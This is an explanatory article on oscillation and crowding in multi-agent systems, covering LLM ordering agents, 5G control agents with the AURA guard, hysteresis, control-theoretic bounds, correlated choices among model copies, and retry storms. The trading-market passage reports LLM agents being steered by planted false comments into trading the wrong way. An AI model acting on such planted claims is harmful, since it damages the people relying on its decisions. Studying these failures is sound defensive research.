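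These results show that language models can pass on a swing that outside code creates. They don't show that models correct each other this way on their own, because the agents were prompted to follow the suggestion and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. The analysis was also exploratory. The original plan counted only runs in which the estimates moved a lot, and two of the models had no such runs with the immediate correction. The paper's September 2026 revision corrects an indexing error that had overstated every delay by one step.

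Itkin's larger study used 400 factual questions. Three agents running a Qwen 3.8 model revised their answers 47 times alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. A verifier, another copy of the model with a short piece of evidence, commented on either the agents' latest answers or their answers from five rounds earlier. Itkin planned to compare how much the share of wrong answers varied in the second half of each run, but the agents often declined to answer, and a refusal is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how these refusals are counted, the estimated effect of the delay on this variation ranges from −0.21 to +0.21 on one set of 200 questions and from −0.14 to +0.13 on the other. The study therefore doesn't show whether late verification made the answers more or less variable.

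When a follow-up analysis treated refusals as a separate kind of response, the late verifier raised the variation in wrong answers by only 0.003 and 0.002 on the two sets. Both 95% intervals include zero, and neither goes above 0.014. The measure's maximum is 0.5, so a large average effect looks unlikely in this set-up, though Itkin chose the analysis after seeing earlier results.

Factual answers may swing less because a late comment can't push a correct answer past the truth. If an agent has already answered "Paris", a late correction to "Paris" changes nothing. But a late instruction to cut 80 words will shorten a draft that is already the right length. Itkin shows that this protection can fail if new errors keep arriving. In one example, an error that can't fall below zero cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 indefinitely.

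### Ordering again before the first order arrives

Models choose their own corrections in the beer game, a classic management exercise about supply chains. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. According to *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Suppose a retailer is 12 crates short and orders 12. A week later the crates haven't arrived, so a retailer that overlooks its first order will order another 12. The writer made the same mistake by cutting another 80 words before the comments reflected the first cut.

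Small changes in customer demand can become large swings in orders further up the supply chain, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that both human players and language model agents do not fully account for the orders they have already placed.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) measured the effect with three kinds of language model agent. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand. A standard rule that orders stock up to a fixed level gave a ratio of 6 to 7, so delay causes large swings even under a sensible rule. The agents' written reasoning mentioned stock on the way, so forgotten orders don't fully explain why the agents did worse than the rule. They tended to run their stock down and then order in bursts. One retailer's orders began 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, although ordering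 less at a time would have cost nothing extra. Despite the swings, customers still got at least 94% of what they wanted in every game.

### Two agents on a 5G network

In these examples, each agent tries to correct its own error. Two agents with opposing goals can also disturb each other when both work as intended. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, built such a pair on a working 5G test system with simulated radio links. The base station has 51 resource blocks, the units of capacity it divides among users in each time slot. Two groups of users share these blocks. Each group has a quota, and a cap limits the total.

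A latency agent protects the first group by raising its quota by two blocks when the group's data take more than 18 milliseconds to arrive. An energy agent lowers the cap by two blocks when less than 72% of the capacity under the cap is in use. Both act every five seconds, and neither has information about the other. Neither is a language model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang gave them simple rules so that any instability would come from the interaction.

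The agents can form a loop:

1. Latency rises, and the latency agent raises the first group's quota.
2. Part of the larger quota goes unused, so the energy agent lowers the cap.
3. Once the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station shrinks them all in proportion. Latency rises again, and the latency agent responds.

### Is a high loop gain enough to cause a cycle?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the pair must enter a repeating cycle if the loop gain exceeds one and the agents act on delayed information. A gain above one would not be enough to cause a cycle here without the delay. Suppose each agent responds to the other's distance from the balance point by moving 1.2 times as far in the opposite direction. If the quota is one block too high, the energy agent sets the cap 1.2 blocks too low. The latency agent then sets the quota 1.44 blocks too high, and the energy agent sets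 the cap 1.73 blocks too low. This is runaway feedback rather than oscillation, because the quota keeps rising and the cap keeps falling until one of them reaches a limit.

Delay makes a cycle possible but doesn't guarantee one, even when the gain is above one. Suppose both agents act at the same moment on the same snapshot, so each responds to a value that is one move old. If the quota and the cap both start one block too high, the agents swing together, setting them 1.2 blocks too low, then 1.44 too high. If one starts too high and the other too low, they still run to their limits without swinging.

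The writer who corrected by two and a half times the error oscillated even without a delay, because each correction reversed the sign of the error. With the latency and energy agents, two reversals cancel out each time around the loop.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang published only a sketch of the proof of the cycle and leave the full argument to a later version. They note that the system has finitely many states and must therefore eventually repeat itself, and they conclude that the repetition is a cycle because the balance point is unstable. But the sketch does not rule out that the system comes to rest at a limit, such as the lowest permitted quota.

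### Feasibility, dwell time and deadband

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's remedy, AURA, is a program that sits between the agents and the network. The agents send it proposals, and it admits only those that pass three checks:

- *Feasibility*: the quotas must fit under the cap, the cap can't exceed 51 blocks, and the first group's quota can't fall below a set minimum.
- *Dwell time*: at least eight seconds must have passed since the last change to the same quantity.
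- *Deadband*: the change must be at least one block.

If two proposals conflict, restoring the latency target takes priority over saving energy. AURA returns each rejected proposal with the reason for the rejection.

The dwell time has to be longer than the delay round the loop, so that each agent sees the effect of one change before making another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put that delay at about seven seconds. A dwell time would also help the writer with *b* = 0.8. If the writer changes the draft only in rounds 1, 4 and 7, each change responds to the current error. The error then falls from 1 to 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008, instead of swinging more and more widely.

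A deadband prevents changes too small to matter. If the writer ignored any change of fewer than 20 words, the editing would end after the first cut, with the draft 20 words over. However, a deadband can leave an error of about that size permanently.

### How well did AURA work?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran four set-ups five times each. Every run lasted six minutes and included two periods of heavy traffic. The figures for the cap leave out the first 40 seconds, when the system was settling.

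| Set-up | Movement of the cap (blocks) | Movement in the second traffic cycle | First group missed its latency target | Second group missed its speed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Latency agent only | 0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 2.0 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 0.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

AURA cut the movement of the cap from 8.4 blocks to 0.4 and nearly ended the starvation of the second group. Without AURA, that group missed its speed target 55% of the time when the latency agent ran alone, and 40% of the time when the energy agent ran too, so the latency agent was enough to starve the group by itself.

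The evidence for a repeating swing is thin. The cap moved again in the second traffic cycle in three of the five runs, by 2, 2 and 6 blocks. Since the energy agent moves the cap two blocks at a time, a change of 2 can be a single step. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that the cap stays still when either agent runs alone, but they report no runs with only the energy agent. The latency agent can't change the cap, so the zero in its row was certain in advance. Some of the movement with both agents may be the energy agent responding to changes in traffic.

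The experiment also provides little evidence about dwell time and deadbands. AURA rejected 548 proposals, 537 for feasibility and 11 for dwell time. None failed the deadband check, because the agents always moved two blocks and the threshold was one. The feasibility check probably worked by breaking the loop, because the base station shrinks the quotas only when they exceed the cap, and AURA never lets that happen. The energy agent can still stop the first group's quota from growing, but it can no longer raise that group's latency by shrinking its quota.

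The system typically settled at quotas of 26 and 18 blocks under a cap of 44. The latency agent could then not raise a quota, and the energy agent could not lower the cap. Both kept proposing these changes, and AURA rejected about 110 proposals per run. Rejected proposals wasted almost no computation with rule-based agents, but with language models each would waste a model response.

This stability came with worse latency for the first group, which missed its target 92.9% of the time with AURA, compared with 84.5% when the agents ran freely and 82.8% with no agents. The figures in every row are high mainly because of noise in the simulated radio. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang removed the agents and fixed the quotas and cap at the values where AURA had settled, the group missed its target 87.0% of the time, so the final settings explain only part of the increase. They suggest letting an agent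 propose a higher quota and a higher cap together, because AURA can admit only one change at a time.

### Two thresholds are steadier than one

Agents that choose between modes can flip back and forth when a measurement hovers near a threshold. Suppose a monitor raises a warning when a score is 85 or below and cancels it when the score rises above 85. Scores of 84, 86, 84 and 86 would switch the warning on and off twice. The monitor in *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) leaves its safe state at 85 or below and returns only at 88 or above, so the same scores would trigger one warning that stays on. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. *Eureka* (2026), a system that organises agents for scientific work, uses it when switching between a general-purpose mode and a specialised one, because small errors in its cost estimates could otherwise make it switch repeatedly.

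The best waiting time depends on how much harm a late switch would do. *Risk-Aware and Stable Edge Server Selection Under Network Latency SLOs* (2026) tested ordinary software that chooses which nearby server should handle a request. With a waiting time, or dwell window, of two, the software changed servers in 11% of steps. A window of six reduced this to 2%, and a window of eight reduced it to zero. The average response time stayed between 0.41 and 0.43 seconds, so most of the switching had not made responses faster. However, the test used a single recording of traffic, and software that never switches would do badly if its server failed.

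*Compass* (2026) chooses between faster and more accurate versions of an AI workflow. It switches to a faster version immediately when requests pile up, but waits several seconds before returning to a slower, more accurate one. An agent team could similarly let any agent stop a dangerous action immediately, but require a wait before work resumes.

Averaging over a longer history can also help. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier simulation study by Itkin, agents were punished after a delay. Agents that reacted immediately to a quiet period took advantage of it and set off swings, while agents that learned from their whole history of punishments did not. These agents were not language models either.

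### What can control theory guarantee for agents?

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study an agent that supervises a physical system and can change its own settings, switch strategies, reorganise its workflow and revise its goals. Each of these changes can be safe alone but cause instability when combined with the others. Eslami and Yu start with the rate at which the system settles when the agent leaves it alone, then subtract an amount for delay and for each kind of change. If the result is positive, the system is certain to settle.

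For an agent that only switches strategies, the average time between switches must be longer than

ln ν / (γ − β × delay)

Here γ is the rate at which the system settles, ν is the largest factor by which one switch can set it back, and β is how much the settling rate falls per unit of delay. In Eslami and Yu's example, the agent must wait an average of 1.3 seconds when there is no delay. If delay halves the settling rate, the wait doubles to 2.6 seconds. If delay reduces the rate to zero, the formula gives no safe waiting time. Their simulation became unstable at waits below about 1.2 seconds, close to the calculated 1.3 seconds.

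They also prove that hysteresis guarantees a minimum time between switches, equal to the gap between the thresholds divided by the maximum rate at which the score can change. The monitor with thresholds at 85 and 88 has a gap of three points, so if its score can't change by more than one point a minute, at least three minutes will pass between switches.

These guarantees cover one agent. In a team, one agent may cause the delay while another switches, so neither can check the budget alone. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor but leave the details to future work. The conditions are also conservative, so a team that breaks them may still be stable. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) discusses a related formula for the waiting time that hysteresis produces, but says it rests on assumptions "which nothing establishes for an agent".

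### Why is a language model's gain hard to measure?

An engineer can measure a thermostat's gain by warming its sensor by one degree and recording how much the heating changes. One could try the same with the writer by telling it that a draft is 100 words too long, then 110, and comparing the average cuts over many runs. But the result would apply only to that draft, that wording and that history of comments. The comment "far too long" might lead to a cut of 50 words or 400.

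Du and Chan (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, that stability proofs usually assume that a component's output stays within known bounds and that a small change in its input causes only a limited change in its output. Language models guarantee neither, so a proof can't treat the gain measured in one situation as an upper limit on the gain in the next.

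Recordings of past runs don't solve the problem either. Itkin tried to estimate the strengths of the immediate and delayed responses from debates between agents, but withdrew that interpretation of the results in the September revision. Some runs that the original analysis treated as delayed had no delay, and no amount of data from such runs can separate the two responses. Many runs were also short, with answers that barely changed.

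Du and Chan recommend that a conventional controller with a proven guarantee make the second-by-second decisions, while the language model adjusts the controller's targets every few seconds or minutes. Engineers can then treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost message and a hallucination as a disturbance, and handle all three with existing methods. This works for a radio network or a robot, but not for a writer agent and a reviewer agent, because no conventional controller could take over the editing. Even for physical systems, Du and Chan find that formal stability proofs are widely missing.

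### Agents that change their minds every round

Small language models can oscillate in simple games without outside correction. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a game with two actions, A and B. Some pairs could exchange non-binding, one-sentence messages before each round.

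Without messages, the agents changed their action in 63.8% of possible cases. Agents that chose at random, independently each time, would change at most half the time, so the switching followed a pattern. Over 90% of Qwen 2.5 7B agents switched in every round. In most pairs where both agents kept alternating, they switched together, both playing A and then both playing B. This happened even in a game where A is the better choice whatever the other player does.

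Messages reduced switching to 18.9%. Of 96 combinations of model, game and description of the situation, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady. The agents also scored better on average, because they mostly settled on both playing A. Messages may have helped partly because of their timing. An agent can learn from a message what its partner intends to do now, but without messages it knows only what the partner did in the previous round. The single round of messages in *DPBench* came too late for this. But ten rounds are too few to show whether the alternation would have continued or died out, and the four models are small and old.

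*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, suggests that the swings are not just random variation. It also tested the models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from their choices. Two of the models still alternated without messages, and messages made the other two unstable when the prompt described the game as a social situation.

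The amount of information in a message also mattered in larger groups. In networks of 50 agents, full-sentence messages either steadied the group's behaviour or made no significant difference. When Lorè and Heydari limited each message to one word, two of the four models became significantly less steady in randomly connected networks than with no messages.

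## Why do agents built on similar models crowd into the same choice?

Some choices are good only if not too many others make them. The standard example is the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur set out in 1994. A bar in Santa Fe is pleasant if at most 60 of its 100 regulars come and unpleasant if more do. Each week, everyone decides at the same time, without talking to the others, and knows only how many people came in previous weeks.

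Suppose all 100 regulars expect this week to be like last week. After a week with 40 visitors, they all expect room, and 100 turn up. The next week they all expect a crowd and nobody comes, and the week after that all 100 are back. Each decision was sensible and based on accurate attendance figures, but the forecast was wrong each time because everyone shared it and acted on it. As with the dining philosophers, better reasoning doesn't help if everyone reasons alike. Old information also contributes to the swing, as it did with late corrections, because each regular reacts to last week's crowd.

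Arthur gave his simulated regulars different ways of forecasting attendance. As Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) explain in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, each regular has several simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week", and follows whichever has worked best recently. Attendance then fluctuates considerably around 60, because the rules give different forecasts.

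The *minority game* is a simpler version. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. With 11 agents, at most five can win a round.

### What similarity costs

If *N* agents each choose one of two sides, scored +1 and −1, the sum of their scores measures the imbalance between the sides. The sum has a variance of *N* if each agent flips a fair coin, and *N*² if all the agents make the same choice and each side is equally likely. For 100 agents, the typical imbalance (the standard deviation of the sum) is 10 with coin flips and 100 with identical choices.

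Most groups fall between these extremes. Let *s*² be the variance of one agent's choice and *r* the average correlation between two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The total then contains *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average choice:

*s*² × ((1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*)

Adding agents shrinks only the first term, so with *r* = 0.2 the variance of the average choice cannot fall below 0.2 times that of a single agent's choice. For 100 agents the figure is 0.208, about the same as for five independent agents. For 100 independent agents it would be 0.01.

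Using the same model doesn't necessarily make *r* positive. Mori and Johnson (2026) point out in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that identical agents are harmless if each makes its own random draw with the same, well-chosen probability. Agents crowd into the same choice when they all read the same history and reach the same conclusion from it.

### A steady crowd is not an oscillation

Variance measures the size of the fluctuations, but not whether the average is too high or whether the swings have a rhythm. Suppose a bar has room for 60:

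- Attendance of 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0 is an oscillation. The average of 50 is below capacity, but the bar is always either packed or empty.
- Attendance of 70, 71, 70, 69, 70, 70 is a persistent crowd. It has almost no variance, but the bar is too full every week.
- Attendance of 100, 100, 0, 100, 0, 0 has the same variance as the oscillation but no regular cycle.

Making the agents choose independently ends an oscillation, but a persistent crowd ends only if they ask for places less often. For example, four agents that each independently ask for a place 85% of the time exceed a capacity of two in 89% of rounds.

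### How alike are language models?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as "name a city". Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's.

| Goal | Two copies of a model agreed | Two people agreed |
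|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 4% |

The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but that doesn't help if both copies choose the same obscure answer. When the goal was to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference.

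Copies also make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula above ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66–70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy.

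Begin and colleagues trace much of this similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers people prefer. In the Tulu 3 models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

Models from different companies may be similar too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate how similarly the models reason, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answer "50%" have perfectly correlated errors even if they reason differently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and still reports that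 the mistakes of more capable models are more alike.

### Do stronger models crowd more?

Mori and Johnson tested this in 43 runs of an El Farol game with three or four agents and one or two places. The agents received the capacity, the number of players and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. They gained a point for taking a place when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Many also had a personality in their prompt, such as cautious or optimistic.

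With four agents and two places, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents choosing by coin flip would do so in 31.25%.

The gap between large and small models is weak evidence, because the runs also differed in personalities and in how the agents randomised, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate in their four-agent runs with large models. They sorted all the agents into three types by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents in those runs belonged to a type whose members took part in overloads in an average of 21% of rounds. But an overload involves at least three of the four agents, since the capacity is two, so a rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in overloads in at least 54%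 of rounds.

The overloads in Mori and Johnson's data seem to come more from agents that persistently ask for a place than from correlated reasoning, the cause they propose. Nearly half of the 154 agents belonged to a type that asked in 85% of rounds on average, and three agents asked in every round and never got a place. Three optimists sharing one place overloaded it 89% of the time, although their choices were almost uncorrelated. Independent agents that each asked 80% of the time would overload it about as often. Another quarter of the agents asked in only 20% of rounds and suffered starvation, with their longest spell without a place averaging 73.5 rounds.

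In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran a minority game with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides, its own recent choices and its score. Agents gained one point for each win and lost one for each loss. Each run had 100 rounds, and the results cover the last 50.

| Pro agents (of 11) | Runs | Pro's score per round minus Flash-Lite's | Variance of the total, per agent (coin flips = 1) |
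|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | 2 | – | 2.59 |

Eleven Flash-Lite agents did about as well as coin flips, losing 0.26 points each per round, while eleven Pro agents lost 0.40. The correlation between the Pro agents' choices was 0.16, so the formula gives a variance per agent of 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, which matches the measured value. This shows that the Pro agents tended to make the same choice, but not that they alternated between choices in a regular cycle.

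Chong and colleagues explain the declining advantage as follows. If the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, a stronger agent gains by choosing the other. Once too many stronger agents do this, the other side becomes the crowded one. The two pulls balance when the share of stronger agents is

weaker agents' lean / (weaker agents' lean + stronger agents' lean)

An agent's lean is its probability of choosing the favoured side minus its probability of choosing the other. Chong and colleagues estimated the lean at 0.078 for Flash-Lite and 0.474 for Pro. From these values, the predicted share of Pro agents at which the advantage disappears is 0.14, or about one and a half agents out of eleven. The advantage did disappear between one and two Pro agents.

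But this agreement could be luck. A single Pro agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error of 0.13, and Flash-Lite's lean is barely distinguishable from zero. The loss with six Pro agents also has a simpler explanation. Six agents that choose alike are a majority of eleven whichever side they pick, so any shared rule would make them lose.

Results from Sinishaw and colleagues' one-off games between copies of a model suggest the opposite. GPT-5.6 Luna coordinated better than the open-weight models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better still, with the best joint result in five of seven kinds of game. In games where two teams competed for a congested resource, eight of eleven open-weight models did worse than the benchmark for uncoordinated play, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did clearly better. The team games excluded the two frontier models because of the cost.

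Copies of a strong model can therefore crowd badly into the same choice, but these studies don't establish that the model's strength is the cause. Nobody has yet run a large repeated game with several model families and enough runs to separate the effect of strength from the effects of prompts and chance.

### Twenty agents that could talk

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let 20 GPT-4o agents move around a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. Agents could message others nearby, but only those inside could tell directly whether the bar was crowded.

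In all ten runs, attendance at the bar climbed to the threshold and tended to settle slightly above it. The agents responded to crowding, but this negative feedback was too weak to keep the bar comfortable. Agents inside chose to stay put in 76.5% of their moves when there was room and in 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents outside chose to stay put in 39.0% of their moves when there was room and in 81.2% when it was crowded. The agents that had been inside longest were the least likely to leave.

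The bar stayed mildly crowded, with some agents coming and going, rather than swinging between full and empty. Distance may have helped prevent such swings, because agents had to walk to the bar from different places and could not all arrive at once. The prompt set no task and never told the agents to avoid crowds, so the crowding was not a failure to follow instructions. The agents seem to have been drawn by the idea of a bar as a place to meet. When Takata and colleagues called it a library, the agents went in individually instead of gathering outside first.

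### When does thinking alike reduce risk?

In a market, it can be useful for agents to trade alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated trading in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, which saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. The others bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language model traders increased. When all the traders were language models, the price was off by 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model.

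Ross and colleagues then gave every language model eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The error grew with the share of language models, and was five to seven times as large in a market made up entirely of them as in one with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

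Shared reasoning lowered risk when the common information was accurate and the agents needed to move the same way, but raised it when they all received the same false information. In El Farol, even accurate information causes trouble if everyone responds to it in the same way. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Because each market used a single model, it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from the shared model and how much from the shared comments.

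In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, while having the same developer made no significant difference. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance of the remainder by at most half. The evidence for the effect of capability is thin, because seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs.

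### Does random choice help?

If 100 agents each go to the 60-place bar with probability 0.6, the average attendance is 60, but the bar is overfull in about 46% of weeks. With a probability of 0.5, it is overfull in only about 2% of weeks, but ten places are empty on average. The right probability depends on the capacity and the number of agents, so choosing it requires knowing both.

Random choice works less well when there are many small resources. If 20 agents each pick one of 20 tasks at random, only about 38% of the agents will have a task to themselves.

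The table shows how much several kinds of randomness and variety reduced the correlation between language model agents in tests. Begin and colleagues measured this correlation in the agents' errors, and Chong and colleagues measured it in the choices of the Pro agents.

| Change | Study | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.3 to 1.0 | Begin and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.54 |
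| Ten different roles, such as sceptic | Begin and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Different models instead of copies | Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Private random number, 2 Pro agents | Chong and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Private random number, 3 Pro agents | Chong and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Private random number, 6 Pro agents | Chong and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Each agent's prompt included a new private random number every round, which the agent could use or ignore. The number did not restore the stronger model's advantage. The agents rarely used it to randomize their choices, although the Flash-Lite agents mentioned it in 88% of their explanations. Pro's choices matched a rule of choosing side A whenever the number was below one half 58% of the time, and Flash-Lite's matched it 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

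Ballestero and colleagues had more success by telling models to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies of the same model then gave different answers more often. Raising the temperature also helped, but the models still agreed with each other more often than people did.

Letting software make the random draw is safer. In some runs, Mori and Johnson's program reversed 15% of the agents' decisions at random, and they report that this kept behaviour more varied than a temperature of 0.7 did. If agents choose both sides equally often, independent reversals at this rate cut the correlation between their decisions roughly in half, since (1 − 2 × 0.15)² = 0.49. But reversals can't disperse a persistent crowd, because an agent that always asks for a place would still ask 85% of the time.

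### Mixed models

Different models agree less often than copies of the same model. When Ballestero and colleagues asked only for a valid answer, agreement averaged 36% across pairs of different models, compared with 58% for copies. Different models still have much in common, and Ross and colleagues' results suggest that buying from several companies may not be enough to prevent crowding if all the models are highly capable.

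Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that mixing models can even do harm. Seven very small models, such as GPT-2, predicted demand for a shared resource, and a program turned each prediction into a probability of asking for a place. When fewer than about half the agents could get a place, mixed models that also learned from experience caused more overload than the simplest population, but they caused less when there was more room. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use identical, cheap software.

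But the simplest population was made up of independent coin flips set to match the capacity, not identical language models. When places were scarce, identical agents that learned had the worst results. The experiment therefore supports well-calibrated coin flips more than identical models. Johnson's explanation also favours variety. Seven agents that move together produce a variance of up to 7² = 49, while mixed agents tended to split into groups of three, three and one, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 if the groups move independently.

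### Staggered timing and prices

Attendance swings less if only ten of the 100 regulars, chosen at random, reconsider each week and the rest repeat their last decision. If those ten all go after a week with at most 60 visitors and all stay away after a busier one, average attendance soon stays between about 55 and 64 instead of swinging between 0 and 100. If the regulars could arrive one by one and count the people inside, the 61st could see that 60 were already there and go home.

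None of these experiments tested whether staggering agents' choices reduces crowding. In *DPBench*, taking turns reduced deadlock for four of five models, but it doesn't correct mistakes that agents share. Begin and colleagues' agents traded one at a time and saw the current price, yet ten of them were no more accurate than one.

The owner of a resource can also change the incentives. Polenakis and colleagues propose that the bar raise its prices when it expects a crowd and offer discounts when it expects a quiet night. Their proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it on language models. They warn that it can cause its own oscillation, in which a discount draws a crowd, the crowd has a bad time and stays away, and the bar offers another discount.

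Identical agents are especially hard to steer with prices. If all 100 would pay up to $10, they all come at $9.99 and none come at $10.01. A price can fill the bar to 60 only if the agents value a visit differently or choose partly at random. A reservation system avoids this problem because the bar can accept 60 requests and refuse the rest.

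## How do retries keep a system overloaded after the cause has gone?

A reservation system can refuse requests it has no room for, but a program whose request fails usually sends it again. This often works, because many faults last only a moment. When a service is overloaded, though, each retry adds to the load that made the first request fail. A *retry storm* is an overload that callers prolong by retrying after its original cause has gone.

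### From a brief spike to a full queue

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulate a small example. A server can handle 10 requests a second, and callers send 9.5. Each caller waits nine seconds for an answer and then sends the request again, up to three times. The storm develops as follows:

1. For 200 seconds, new requests arrive at 20 a second, and the queue grows by about ten requests every second.
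2. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one needs more than nine seconds to reach the front. Its caller gives up and sends a second copy.
3. The first copy is still in the queue, so the server works on it anyway and produces an answer that nobody is waiting for. Meanwhile the second copy is getting old too.
4. The spike ends, and new requests fall back to 9.5 a second. But if every attempt times out, callers send each request four times, which makes 38 a second for a server that can handle 10.

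In the simulation, the queue still had not emptied 600 seconds after the spike ended. The server was working at full speed, but almost none of its answers arrived in time. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would have shrunk by half a request per second and emptied in about 200 seconds.

Mogul and Ramakrishnan's router also spent all its time on work it then discarded, but it recovered as soon as traffic fell. With retries, a fall in new traffic is not enough for the server to recover, because its own delays cause the extra requests.

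### Why the failure is metastable

Alvaro and colleagues show that whether a server with retries clears its queue can depend on the queue's starting length, whereas a stable queue empties and an unstable one grows from any starting length. When the queue is short, requests finish in time, so few callers retry and the queue stays short. When the queue is full, most requests time out, and the retries keep it full. The loop gain is below one when the queue is short and above one when it is full. Such a system is *metastable*, meaning that it stays in either condition for a long time but a shock can move it from one to the other.

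The simple arithmetic gives a tipping point of 90 waiting requests, while the paper gives figures between 65 and 100. Alvaro and colleagues also prove that in their model a full queue always drains eventually, through a lucky run of fast responses or few arrivals, but this can take a very long time. For an example with two servers in a row, they estimate a time scale of ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

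Recovery takes longer with more arrivals, a slower server, a shorter timeout or a larger queue capacity, although extra capacity may look like a safety margin. If the queue held only 50 requests, the server would reach each one within about five seconds, well before the timeout. In the example, cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second emptied the queue quickly. This small cut was probably enough because a full queue of 100 takes about ten seconds to clear, only just longer than the timeout, so some requests still succeeded. A server with a much longer queue might need a much larger cut.

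In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weakness in a design from the breakdown it can cause. A metastable *fault* is a loop of components that would each settle if left alone but can disturb one another as they try to recover. A metastable *failure* occurs when the loop keeps the system from settling even under normal load. They prove that a failure requires a fault. Whether a fault leads to a failure depends on the order in which the system does its work.

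In one simulated retry storm, a server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and callers repeat unanswered requests every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests keeps growing. Two changes prevent this. Callers can wait longer after each failure, or the server can avoid that extra waiting by answering first-time requests before retries.

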